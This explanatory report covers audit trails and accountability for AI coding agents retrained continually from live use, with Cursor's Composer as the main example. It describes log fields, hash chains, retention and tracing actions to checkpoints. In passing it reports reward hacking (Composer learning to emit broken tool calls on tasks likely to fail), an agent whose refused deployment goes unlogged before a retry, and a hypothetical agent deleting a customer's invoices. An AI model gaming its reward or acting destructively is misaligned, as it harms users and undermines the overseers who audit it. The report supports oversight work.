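# Accountability and audit trails for AI agents that train, serve and act in one loop

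## How training, serving and acting became one loop

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, change files or send messages. Holding an agent to account means establishing what it did, whether the rules allowed it, and which person or organisation is responsible. This is easier when the agent stays the same for months, but some agents now change much more often. Their operator serves one version of the model to users, records its work, turns the records into training data and releases a new version within hours. In this train, serve and act loop, the records needed to examine the agent's behaviour also help train its next version.

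### Composer, an agent that learns from its users

Composer is the model behind the coding agent of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor's *Composer*, the 2025 post introducing the first version, lists tools for reading and editing files, running terminal commands and searching a codebase by meaning. A tool call is the model's request for an outside program to do one of these things, with arguments such as a file name and the lines to replace. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. For Composer 2, the March 2026 version, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that input as a system message, the format for tool calls, information about recent files, the user's past messages and the current task. The model itself is a set of about a trillion numbers, called weights. A checkpoint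 is a saved copy of the weights that an operator can serve or train further.

Cursor trains Composer largely by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, called the reward. One attempt at a task is called a rollout, which for a coding agent is a whole working session in which the model acts, reads what its tools return and acts again. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during training. Dzhulgakov says a session takes something like 50 turns. Each action is sampled from a probability distribution that depends on the task, all earlier actions and tool results, and the model's weights. At the end, the session receives a reward for correct, succinct code that follows good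 engineering practice, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring sessions more probable. The same request with the same history can therefore lead to a different action after the weights change.

Most of this happens in simulation. Cursor takes a coding task, runs several rollouts of it in isolated copies of a codebase, and compares the results. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the computer is easy to simulate this way, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. They therefore trained on sessions with real users.

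The cycle starts with a checkpoint that is already serving users. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's actions, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these interactions. Data pipelines turn the responses into rewards. The trainer then calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint. Because this checkpoint might be unexpectedly worse than the old one, Cursor runs it against its test suites, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of the company's own engineers. If the tests show no significant regression, the checkpoint goes to users and the collection starts again. The whole process takes about five hours, and Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor can ship an improved Composer that often.

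The loop runs fast because the training method needs fresh data. The trainer uses recorded sessions to estimate which direction to move the weights, and the estimate is sound only for the weights that produced those sessions. After an update, the old sessions come from a model that is no longer in service. Getting fresh data, which specialists call on-policy data, requires releasing the new model to users and collecting their reactions quickly. A reviewer who held back a checkpoint for a day would therefore either stop the learning for a day or let it continue on stale sessions.

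Cursor had tried the method before on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and its reward was simple. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give an example in which the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to the paper, most other providers trained on static datasets or paid people to label examples, and released a new model every few months.

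An agent's session is harder to score than a keypress. Cassano told Sequoia Capital only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about what the model produced, and neither he nor Dzhulgakov would describe the reward for the simulated training. Learning from live use cannot create a model from scratch, Cassano said, because nobody gives feedback on an agent too poor to use. Dzhulgakov said that each live request yields one attempt at a task, while a simulation can yield 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. Cassano also expects the time between versions to grow again, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users judge the results later.

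### How closed the loop is

Operators close the loop to different degrees, and the resulting arrangements pose quite different problems. In the loosest, a company periodically retrains on logs. It collects records of use, trains a new model when the old one is out of date, and releases it under a new name. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, call this train-then-fix and describe it as the norm for deployed RL systems. People decide when performance has dropped far enough to justify another round of training.

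By its own account, Cursor updates Tab and Composer almost continuously from live use. Systems other than language models have also worked this way. Behdin and colleagues describe an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021 to match drivers to riders, which updated itself from the outcomes of its own matches. Cursor also continues to issue named releases alongside the unnamed ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) appeared on 9 February, Composer 2 followed in March, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) dates the next version to 18 May. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions under one product name in a single week.

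Researchers have proposed tighter loops than this. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that would collect live rollouts from any harness that talks to its model through a chat interface, store them in a buffer and train on them in the background. Any company with an agent could then have a loop like the one Cursor built for itself. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights in the middle of a task, by default after every five agent steps. It trains the model on text from the run so far and discounts repetition, so a token whose phrase has already appeared f times counts for 1/(1 + f), down to a set minimum. Behdin and colleagues sketch an ideal learner that would decide for itself when and how to update. The first two are research systems, the third is a sketch, and none is evidence that a commercial operator works this way.

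A loop can also close through the actions a model takes during training. Composer 2's simulated rollouts use real tools. According to Cursor, each rollout runs in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser, on the same computing platform that runs the company's commercial cloud agents. Some tools call a shadow copy of Cursor's production backend. The machines can reach the internet only through a proxy that enforces rules on each request and strips out sensitive headers "to limit any external impact". Without such a control, a rollout could act on other people's systems during training. The weights can also change during a rollout, because the servers load new ones as soon as the trainer has them. A single training session may therefore be the work of more than one version of the model. In live service, changing the weights mid-session is still only a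 research proposal.

### What the older order took for granted

Organisations usually control software with serious consequences by developing, testing and approving it before they operate it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, illustrate this sequence with an invented bank. A risk committee approves a base model and a training dataset, engineers adapt the model and set its guardrails, and the bank releases it to some customers as a mortgage assistant. Months later a customer complains about bad advice, and the bank's reviewers want to know which version was live that day, with which settings, and who had approved them. Ojewale and colleagues argue that even in this slow-moving case organisations often cannot tell, because the information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

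The sequence rests on the assumption that the tested version is the version in use. Cursor tests each checkpoint before deploying it, but only a test that finishes within the cycle can inform the decision to deploy. By the time an outside examination that takes three weeks is finished, the checkpoint it examined will have long been out of service. Model cards, the standard summaries that developers publish with a release, have the same weakness, and Ojewale and colleagues call them snapshots at a point in time. A version also consists of more than its weights. When Cursor evaluates a checkpoint of Composer 2 during training, it also pins the versions of the production backend and the editor, because the behaviour that users see depends on all three.

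Continual deployment also undermines the assumption that operating records only describe the system, because production data are training data, as Behdin and colleagues put it. A decision about what to keep in the log is therefore also a decision about the next model, whereas a bank's transaction log does not alter the bank's software. For example, when Cursor discarded sessions with invalid tool calls, Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An employee who deletes or relabels records may be tampering with evidence and retraining the model at the same time. The records are also not independent observations, since the model's past actions influence what its users ask for later.

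The older order also assumed that training has no outside effects. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Dzhulgakov said that a simulated rollout that goes wrong wastes some processor time, while a live one gives a real person a bad result, so the operator needs a much higher minimum standard for live rollouts. When the training episodes are customers' sessions, their most common result is a change to somebody's files. When simulated rollouts have real tools and a network connection, preventing outside effects depends on a proxy and its rules, which someone has to maintain and check.

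### Accountability, and the evidence it needs

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, using the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The paper defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

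An audit trail is the main body of that evidence. Ojewale and colleagues define it as a chronological record of events and governance decisions that is tamper-evident, meaning that a later alteration would show. It links technical facts, such as which data and settings went into a model, to the people who owned, approved or waived something.

The two papers disagree somewhat about how much accountability requires. Nian and colleagues require only that compliance be determined and responsibility assigned. Ojewale and colleagues, following an older literature on institutions, also require identifiable actors, a body that can question them (an internal review, a regulator or a court) and the possibility of consequences. The wider definition is more useful for an operator that changes its model several times a day. Even if the operator keeps a flawless record of every checkpoint, nobody is held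 to account if no one outside the engineering team has the right to read it. Nian and colleagues' claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability is compatible with the wider definition, because it leaves open what else accountability requires.

Monitoring and observability serve the people who run a system. Monitoring means watching chosen measures while the system operates, such as error rates, data drift or breaches of a safety limit, so that somebody can step in. Observability is the wider ability to see what is happening inside a system from its dashboards and traces (the ordered records of single runs). An audit can still fail when either is excellent. A dashboard may display every prompt and tool name but leave out who approved an action, on whose behalf the agent acted, or any protection against later edits. Nian and colleagues note that auditors then cannot determine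 from the dashboard whether the email broke the rules or who was responsible. Machine-learning experiment trackers have a similar gap. They log data, code versions and scores in detail but, as Ojewale and colleagues observe, often omit who approved a change and why.

Nian and colleagues also criticise Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail for covering the model's training, fine-tuning and deployment but not the agent's tool calls, retries, handoffs and approvals. For an ordinary product, these two kinds of record could be kept in separate systems. In a train, serve and act loop, they must be linked, because the tool calls an agent makes in the morning become training data for the model that serves users that evening.

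### Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues give the most developed argument for accepting these complications. They define a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. They then consider what they call measurable deployment, where the agent is too limited to find an ideal policy but a reward signal remains available after release. They argue that no fixed policy stays the best one within reach in this situation, because the agent's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings change for other reasons, the operator's goals shift, and circumstances arise that no training phase contained. In their view, freezing the model therefore discards information about how to do better. They allow exceptions, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

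Their evidence is about performance. In a small experiment with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts, a frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning still works. Lyft's self-updating algorithm brought in over $30 million of additional revenue a year. But Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they ran long experiments that switched the service back and forth between the old and new policies.

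The opposing case is that an operator can test a fixed release exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish the bounds of its performance before anyone relies on it, and an auditor can examine the same release a year later. Behdin and colleagues state this objection fairly and reply that fixed policies are no safer in practice, since they either degrade or need human intervention. The reply works against a model that nobody ever updates, but it is weaker against periodic retraining with a proper test and approval each time, which they accept as a legitimate way of learning. The remaining dispute is over who should trigger an update. They regard dependence on human judgement as a limit on the agent, but the human decision is valuable for accountability because it attaches a name and a reason to the change. By their own account, their argument also applies only where the reward signal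 can be trusted, and Composer's broken tool calls suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

As a middle way, some recent work keeps the weights frozen and has the agent learn through what it stores and reads back. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that the feedback deployed agents produce in their ordinary work is enough to learn from without changing the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning through weights and learning through memory under one protocol. It finds that reinforcement learning can refine how agents use retained experience, which is a reason to expect operators to combine the two. If the weights stayed frozen, an auditor would still have to track changes in the agent's memory. Ojewale and colleagues already ask operators to version prompts, search indexes and tool definitions as carefully as weights, and an agent's accumulated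 notes seem to belong on that list.

A fixed release is also not perfectly reproducible. Computers round off when they add fractional numbers, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order varies from run to run. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the same model version can assign slightly, or sometimes very, different probabilities to the same words. According to Dzhulgakov, engineers can remove nearly all of this variation, but the system may then run two or three times slower. An auditor can therefore repeat a test on a stored checkpoint and expect similar scores, but may not be able to reproduce a particular action.

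Even an operator that ships a new model every five hours could probably keep every checkpoint. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor sent its servers only the difference between successive versions, and the servers rebuilt an exact copy. Each difference was a few gigabytes, for a model of about a terabyte. Live updates take larger steps, so their differences may be larger, but storing them all would probably still be practical.

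## What to record about each action, and how to protect the record

Keeping every checkpoint lets an auditor rerun an old model, but the weights contain no history of the agent's actions, so the operator has to record each action when it happens. Nian and colleagues work out what the record must contain from the finding that an auditor eventually has to deliver. A complete finding identifies an action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. They write this as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), with one symbol for each part, and derive one requirement for the record from each part.

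The record has five requirements, and each can fail while the others hold. Action recoverability means an auditor can reconstruct what the agent did, including the arguments and results of a tool call. Lifecycle coverage extends the record to the phases around an action, such as refused attempts, retries and approvals. Policy checkability means a program can decide from the record whether the agent followed a given rule. Responsibility attribution connects an action to the whole chain behind it, from the tool back to the person who gave the instruction. Evidence integrity means nobody can change the record unnoticed, and the other four requirements depend on it.

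### Scoring a small log

Nian and colleagues define measures for these requirements. Suppose, for example, that an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a billing program and deploy the fix. The company's rules apply to six steps in the run. To reconstruct a step, an auditor needs four fields: the tool, its arguments, its result and the time.

| Step | What happened | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
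| 1 | The agent queried the customer database | Tool, time |
| 2 | It edited a file in the billing program | Tool, arguments, result, time |
| 3 | It ran the tests | Tool, time |
| 4 | It tried to deploy the repair, and a policy check refused | None |
| 5 | A manager approved the deployment | None |
| 6 | The agent deployed the repair | Tool, arguments, result, time |

The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all, which here is 4/6, or 0.67. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields kept for each logged action, which here is (2/4 + 4/4 + 2/4 + 4/4) / 4 = 0.75. An operator needs both numbers, because a log that kept only the tool's name for all six actions would have perfect coverage but a fidelity of 0.25.

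The run has five phases: investigation, repair, refused deployment, approval and deployment. The log covers three of them, so its lifecycle phase coverage is 0.6. The missing phases contain two steps, which Nian and colleagues call the gap burden. Without those steps, an auditor would see a clean deployment and miss that the agent was refused and then tried again. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their measure, which is that a record may not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest explicit markers for where each phase begins and ends.

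Suppose the company has four rules. Edits must stay within the billing program, and software can check this because the log contains each edit's arguments. Tests must run before any deployment, which software can check from the logged tool names and times. No query may return more than 100 customers, but the log omits query results. A manager must approve each deployment, but the log doesn't record approvals. Nian and colleagues would classify the last two rules as "undecidable", a third possible outcome beside compliance and violation. Their structural policy decidability rate is the share of rules that can be decided from the record, here 2/4, or 0.5.

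If the agent made another thousand edits and the harness recorded each in full, action coverage would rise to 1,004/1,006 and record fidelity to 1,003/1,004, but decidability would stay at 0.5. This is because two runs that differ only in whether a manager approved the deployment leave the same log, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart. The log therefore can't show whether any rule about approval was followed, such as that nobody may approve their own request or that an approval lapses after an hour. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every record that could bear on it. They concede that this is "not a deep result". One approval entry with the manager's identity, the request and the time would make all the approval rules checkable and raise decidability to 0.75.

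A program can also give the wrong answer about whether a rule was followed. If the agent had edited a file outside the billing program and that edit never reached the log, the check would still report compliance. Unlogged actions also make coverage hard to measure. We know the denominator in the example is six only because the example is invented. On a real system, nobody knows how many actions are missing from the log unless a second, independent source counted them.

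The framework has other limits, which Nian and colleagues acknowledge. It handles only rules that a program can check mechanically, so it cannot determine whether an email disclosed information that would identify a customer. An execution counts as auditable when every measure meets its threshold, but the paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds.

### The fields a loop needs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one of the existing proposals for a standard record. It requires eleven fields, including the time, the kind of action, its outcome, and identifiers for the record, the agent and the session. The outcome can be success, failure, timeout, denial or escalation to a person, so the log can also record refusals. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards.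 It is an individual proposal in its first version, and it expired by its own terms on 29 September 2026. Sharif intends it for the standards track, but it is not an adopted standard.

The format also suits an agent whose model seldom changes. It requires a version number for the agent's software but makes the model's name optional, and the examples it gives are ordinary dated releases. An investigator could not use such a name to tell apart the 33 checkpoints that Composer's cycle allows in a week. The record for a loop needs a hash of the checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash.

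| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint | Dozens of different models share one product name |
| Versions of the harness, its instructions and the tools | The same weights behave differently, and nobody can say why |
| Full arguments and results | The log proves that a call took place but not what it did |
| Retries, refusals, timeouts and errors | A workaround looks like a clean run |
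| Approval: who, for which request, when | Every rule about approval becomes undecidable |
| Time and the source of the clock | Investigators cannot put records from different systems in order |
| Session and preceding record | Single steps do not add up to a run |
| Purpose: training, evaluation or live use | Investigators cannot tell whether a customer, a test or a simulated task led to the action |

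The last field is specific to systems of this kind and is not in Sharif's lists of mandatory and optional fields. Composer's simulated rollouts share a platform with Cursor's commercial agents, so the same command could appear in the logs of either. The label shows whose rules applied and who might have been harmed. It also helps operators keep test sessions out of the training data.

Sharif's format has a useful way to avoid repeating details of the harness and tools in every record. The first record of each session should contain a hash of the agent's configuration and a list of the tools it may use. Later records can omit both, as long as any change during the session produces its own record.

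### Records made for learning

The operator of a loop already keeps detailed records because the trainer cannot work without them, and in some respects they are better than an ordinary audit log. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes how Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a large model for scientific work. When enough rollouts have finished to fill a training batch, the system pauses the unfinished ones, updates the weights, and lets the new model continue where the old one stopped. A single answer can therefore mix versions, as Composer's training sessions can, so a log with one checkpoint per session would be wrong. To correct for the mixing, the system stores the version that produced each token and the probability that version gave it. The trainer then weights what it learns from each token by the ratio of the current model's probability to the stored one, within fixed limits.

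The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai company that trains agents to operate desktop software and websites, describes a tidier way to change models. Before loading new weights, the system stops issuing model calls and waits for those in progress to finish, but keeps tasks open. A task may therefore span several model versions, but each call uses only one, so a checkpoint field on every call is enough to identify the version used.

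Shanghai AI Laboratory also keeps two records of each agent session. A "Replay Buffer" holds the actions, what the agent observed, the reward and notes on the process. A separate "Trace Store" holds the exact tokens and their probabilities. Shared session and segment markers connect the two, so an engineer can trace an action to the tokens that requested it.

Training and auditing need different records. The system behind Intern-S2-Preview discards a rollout if its oldest part is more than three updates behind the current model. In reasoning training, it also filters out groups of attempts that all earned the same reward, since equal rewards don't show which attempt was better. NorthCUA's method for hard tasks saves the computer's state at intermediate goals and tries several continuations from there. The resulting training example contains only the successful path, and the failed branches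 remain separate exploration records. These choices make sense for training, but an auditor also has to count the stale rollouts and failed branches, because an unsuccessful attempt can still send an email or delete a file. An auditor also needs the name of the manager who approved a command and a record protected from the company's own staff, neither of which is useful for training.

The model's input can also differ from what happened. NorthCUA gives the model a limited number of recent screenshots, marks the older ones to show where the agent clicked, and replaces old text with summaries. It stores the full execution record separately. An investigator may need both the record and the input. If a user had forbidden the agent to touch a folder and a summary dropped that instruction, the full record would contain it, but only the model's input would show that the instruction was missing when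 the agent acted.

NorthCUA's way of recording inspections is worth copying. After the first agent finishes, a second agent inspects the result, sometimes by running commands in the same workspace. The system saves evidence of the final state before the inspection and logs the inspector's actions separately, so that nobody later attributes them to the first agent.

It seems safest to write and protect a complete record first, and to make the training data from a copy. The trainer can then discard, relabel and summarise the copied data without destroying evidence.

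### Where to capture an action

An action passes through several pieces of software on its way into the world, and an operator can record it at any of them.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The exact input and output of the model, and the checkpoint in use | Whether a tool call ran, and what it changed |
| Harness | The assembled input, tool calls, results, retries and approvals in a session | Whatever the harness drops or misreports |
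| Tool gateway | Each call's arguments and result, and the decision to allow or block it | Actions that go around the gateway, and what a script does once a permitted call has started it |
| Network | Connections, destinations and volumes of data | Changes to local files, and usually the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Receiving service | The request that arrived, and its effect there | The user's instruction, and attempts that never arrived |

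The model server is a convenient place to record actions because the operator need not alter the agent. Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its model with several outside harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and captured the tokens at the server while the harnesses ran as usual. A server log can prove that the model requested a deployment, but not that the deployment occurred. A gateway between the agent and its tools comes closer to recording what happened, but it can miss much of what a coding agent does. One permitted terminal command can start a script that contacts two hundred websites, and the gateway will log one call. The network log would contain all two hundred connections, but not who requested them.

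The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives the example of an agent that has to export a document as a PDF. Many audit logs record only the command, which in this case shows that the agent attempted the export. Checking the folder shows that a file exists, but only opening the file shows whether it has the right contents.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is the best developed proposal for combining the sources. The user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part. Every record carries a common trace identifier and a reference to the event that led to it, so an auditor can join the records up afterwards. The architecture has records for conversations, actions, delegation and changes in permission. From the sequence of permission changes, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any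 moment. This too is an Internet-Draft, by employees of Ericsson and the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. It is an individual proposal with informational status, and it expires on 19 November 2026 unless someone renews it. The field names are still placeholders.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz insist that records be stored separately from the agent, because an agent's account of itself cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. They want the service to record each request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. NorthCUA follows part of this principle for practical reasons. Each agent's tools run in a temporary sandbox, but a central controller keeps the record, so it survives when the system deletes the sandbox.

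Separate sources also supply the independent count that the coverage measure needs. If a service received 20 requests from an agent and the harness logged 18 of them, at least two are missing and the harness's coverage of such requests is at most 90%. The comparison can't be made if the service keeps no log or refuses to share it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture does not handle a hostile service that declines to record, or operators who collude across all the roles.

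### Making alterations visible

Nian and colleagues rank record protection in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, a chain of hashes ties each entry to those before it. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check without trusting the system that made them.

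The chain works by computing, for every new entry eᵢ, a hash that also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and the two bars mean joining the texts end to end. Take three entries and let numbers stand in for their text: a database query (12), a file edit (45) and a deployment (7). As a toy hash function, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from h₀ = 0:

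- h₁ = 7 × 0 + 12 = 12
- h₂ = 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, which leaves 29
- h₃ = 7 × 29 + 7 = 210, which leaves 10

If someone later changes the edit from 45 to 46, h₂ becomes 30 and h₃ becomes 17. The stored values no longer match the entries, starting with the altered one. The toy function is easy to cheat, because also changing the deployment from 7 to 0 brings the final value back to 10. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry that gives the same hash. These systems also need a fixed way of writing each entry, because an extra space or a different order of fields would change the hash. Sharif's format prescribes an existing standard for this.

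A chain alone does not stop someone who controls the storage, because they can recompute it. After the change to 46, the forger replaces 29 and 10 with 30 and 17, and the chain is valid again. The forger can also delete the deployment at the end, because the remaining two entries still form a valid chain. Anchoring defends against both by storing the latest hash where the operator cannot rewrite it. An auditor who holds the value 10 from that day will notice the 17. Sharif's format closes each session with a count of its records and a hash that covers the whole sequence, and Sharif recommends depositing that hash in a separate append-only system. An operator who anchored only once a day could rewrite up to a day's entries, and Composer's cycle can produce nearly five checkpoints in that time. Anchoring at least at every release would secure the record before the next model took over.

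How much a signature proves depends on who holds the key. In Sharif's format, the agent signs its own records. That stops a storage administrator from altering them, but whoever controls the agent's computer can still sign a false one. In the architecture of Kuehlewind and Birkholz, an auditing service separate from the agent signs each record with its own key and registers it in a transparency log, an append-only public or semi-public list. The log returns a receipt, after which nobody can deny that the record existed in that form. Registration also supports the claim that the record existed at a certain time. To support the claim that it is authentic, the architecture adds attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration of the machine that produced the record. When an operator has an interest in how its own loop appears, a separate signer is clearly better, though it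 costs more to run.

A hash chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since they were added, but not that the record is complete or true. If the agent in the example had edited a second file and the harness had not logged it, the chain would still read 12, 29, 10 and pass every check, including the signature and anchor. The same would happen if the real edit had been 46 and the harness had originally logged 45. Checking whether the entries match events requires comparing them with other sources, such as the service's log or the state of the files.

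Protecting a log late has a similar limit. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log certifies only that it has not changed since the signing, so somebody may have edited it before then.

### Evidence that better records are practical

Nian and colleagues support their case with results from three tools, all of which they developed themselves.

The paper uses a scan of six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, to show that current agent software is unprepared. The scanner reads source code without running it and looks for known security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical, but placed only 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper argues that software with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the harder demands of an audit, and calls the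 number a lower bound. But the findings are evidence of weak security more than of missing records, since a tool can accept dangerous input and still log it perfectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. A later version produced 680 findings on the assistant OpenClaw and automatically classed 615 as likely false positives. Most of those 615 concerned OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plug-in system, so the proportion may not hold for the six projects.

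Aegis is a program that intercepts a model's tool calls, examines their arguments, and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It then writes a signed and chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median, it would add less than half a second to a session of 50 calls, whereas a single model response takes between one and thirty seconds. Time spent reviewing held calls is additional. Aegis recorded the immediate caller and the session, but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

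Aegis blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If errors were independent, a session of 50 harmless calls would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.988⁵⁰). Operators of a coding agent would probably mind these interruptions much more than the milliseconds of delay. They could avoid the interruptions by using the gateway only to record, but it could then no longer block anything.

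The remaining experiment tested a way to attribute text to agents after the logs have disappeared. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that an auditor who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents working together, it attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly. When all agent identifiers were removed, correct attribution of passages fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, which is too low to assign blame fairly, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%. The method also works only if the operator built the signal into the agents beforehand, and it was not tested against someone trying to erase the signal. It cannot recover a field, such as an approval, that left no trace in the text.

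The three studies were separate, and none of them audited one deployed system from beginning to end. All the software was open source, so the results do not cover the records that commercial operators keep privately. The studies do show that recording adds little delay, so delay is not a plausible reason for an operator to keep no record of approvals or refusals.

### Storage, retention and deletion

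Storage is not much of an obstacle either. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. The estimate assumes records of at most two kilobytes, which contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the contents. Full text needs more space, but a billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, need only about four gigabytes.

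Careless logging can multiply the storage needed, because an agent's harness resends the whole history to the model on every turn. If each of 50 turns adds the same amount of text, saving every input in full takes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of storage for 50 units of new material. Shanghai AI Laboratory avoids the repetition by storing only what each turn adds, in a branching structure from which it can rebuild any complete input. Screenshots take more space than text. NorthCUA's broad training collection contains over four million interaction steps, and one screenshot per step at a megabyte each would take about four terabytes, which is still only about the size of four full copies of a model like Composer 2.

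How long to keep the records is harder to settle. Sharif recommends at least 12 months after the end of the session for systems that European law classes as high-risk, and six months for others. At one checkpoint every five hours, six months covers almost 900 versions of the model. Someone might notice an odd behaviour only after the operator has deleted the sessions the model learned it from. Keeping all sessions until no model trained on them, directly or through earlier versions, is in use would mean keeping them for as long as the loop runs. A reasonable compromise is to delete the contents on a schedule and keep technical details, such as checkpoint hashes, tool names, outcomes and rewards, for much longer.

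Deletion can also be a legal requirement, because the EU's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Users paste names, addresses and passwords into conversations with agents, and agents read more such data from files and databases. An auditor needs a full record of arguments and results, but a privacy officer would prefer not to hold one because it would contain this data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it.

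Deleting a record from a hash chain is difficult because the next entry contains that record's hash. Sharif's format replaces the deleted record with a tombstone, a stub that holds the original identifier and time, the reason for the deletion, and the deleted record's hash, so that the chain can still be checked. The stub also keeps the old signature, but nobody can verify it without the deleted content, and the format does not require a new one. An employee with write access could invent a privacy request to delete the record of an embarrassing action, and the session would still match even an anchored hash. The operator should therefore log each deletion as a new signed event that names the person who authorised it.

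It is better to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. Both Internet-Drafts favour putting only a hash of the content in the protected log and keeping the content in a separate store with tighter access. An auditor with permission can fetch the content and check it against the hash, and the operator can later erase it without disturbing the chain. Until the content is erased, the two stores together hold the full record. Afterwards, the hash can only confirm a guess at the content. This is a risk with short items such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to each item before hashing, and destroying that value along with the content, prevents this.

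The identifiers that connect records also disclose information. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that services sharing a trace identifier can follow a user's activity from one service to the next, and that even a registered hash discloses that an interaction took place at a certain time. They suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain of names with an opaque code when a request leaves the organisation. The operator then has to protect the table that translates the codes, because nobody can reconnect the records without it.

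Erasing a conversation from both stores does not remove its influence on any model that trained on it, so the operator may have a checkpoint whose behaviour it can no longer fully explain. If the protected log keeps the session's random identifier, its reward and the checkpoint it helped to train, investigators can at least establish that a deleted session contributed to that checkpoint, and when.

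## Tracing an action to a model version, its training data and a responsible person

Investigations usually start with a complaint about a single action. Suppose a customer asks a coding agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a folder of invoices. When the customer notices ten days later, the company has to find out which component executed the deletion, what caused the model to choose it, and who is responsible for it.

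The harness log and the customer's file system can establish what was executed. They might show that a certain checkpoint requested the deletion, that the harness ran the command, and that the folder disappeared a second later. But several causes could explain these events, and the company needs a different remedy for each. The customer's request may have been vague, a file in the folder may have contained text that the model took for an instruction, or the harness may have cut the customer's warning out of the model's input. Training may also have rewarded earlier versions for freeing as much space as possible.

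Knowing the cause doesn't settle who is responsible. If the cause was a faulty reward, the company could hold responsible the engineer who wrote it, the manager who released the checkpoint, or whoever let the agent delete files without asking for approval. The company may also owe the customer compensation under its contract, even if nobody finds the cause.

### The lineage graph

Investigators need linked records to trace an action to its origins. When an agent trains, serves and acts in one loop, these records form a graph in which each entry links to earlier ones.

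| Entry | Identifier | Where it leads back to |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Session and number of the call | Checkpoint, harness version, user's request |
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights | Parent checkpoint, training batch, trainer's code and settings |
| Training batch | Hash of the list of sessions | Traces in the batch, and the reward each one earned |
| Reward | Version of the reward code | The engineer who changed it, and the approval |
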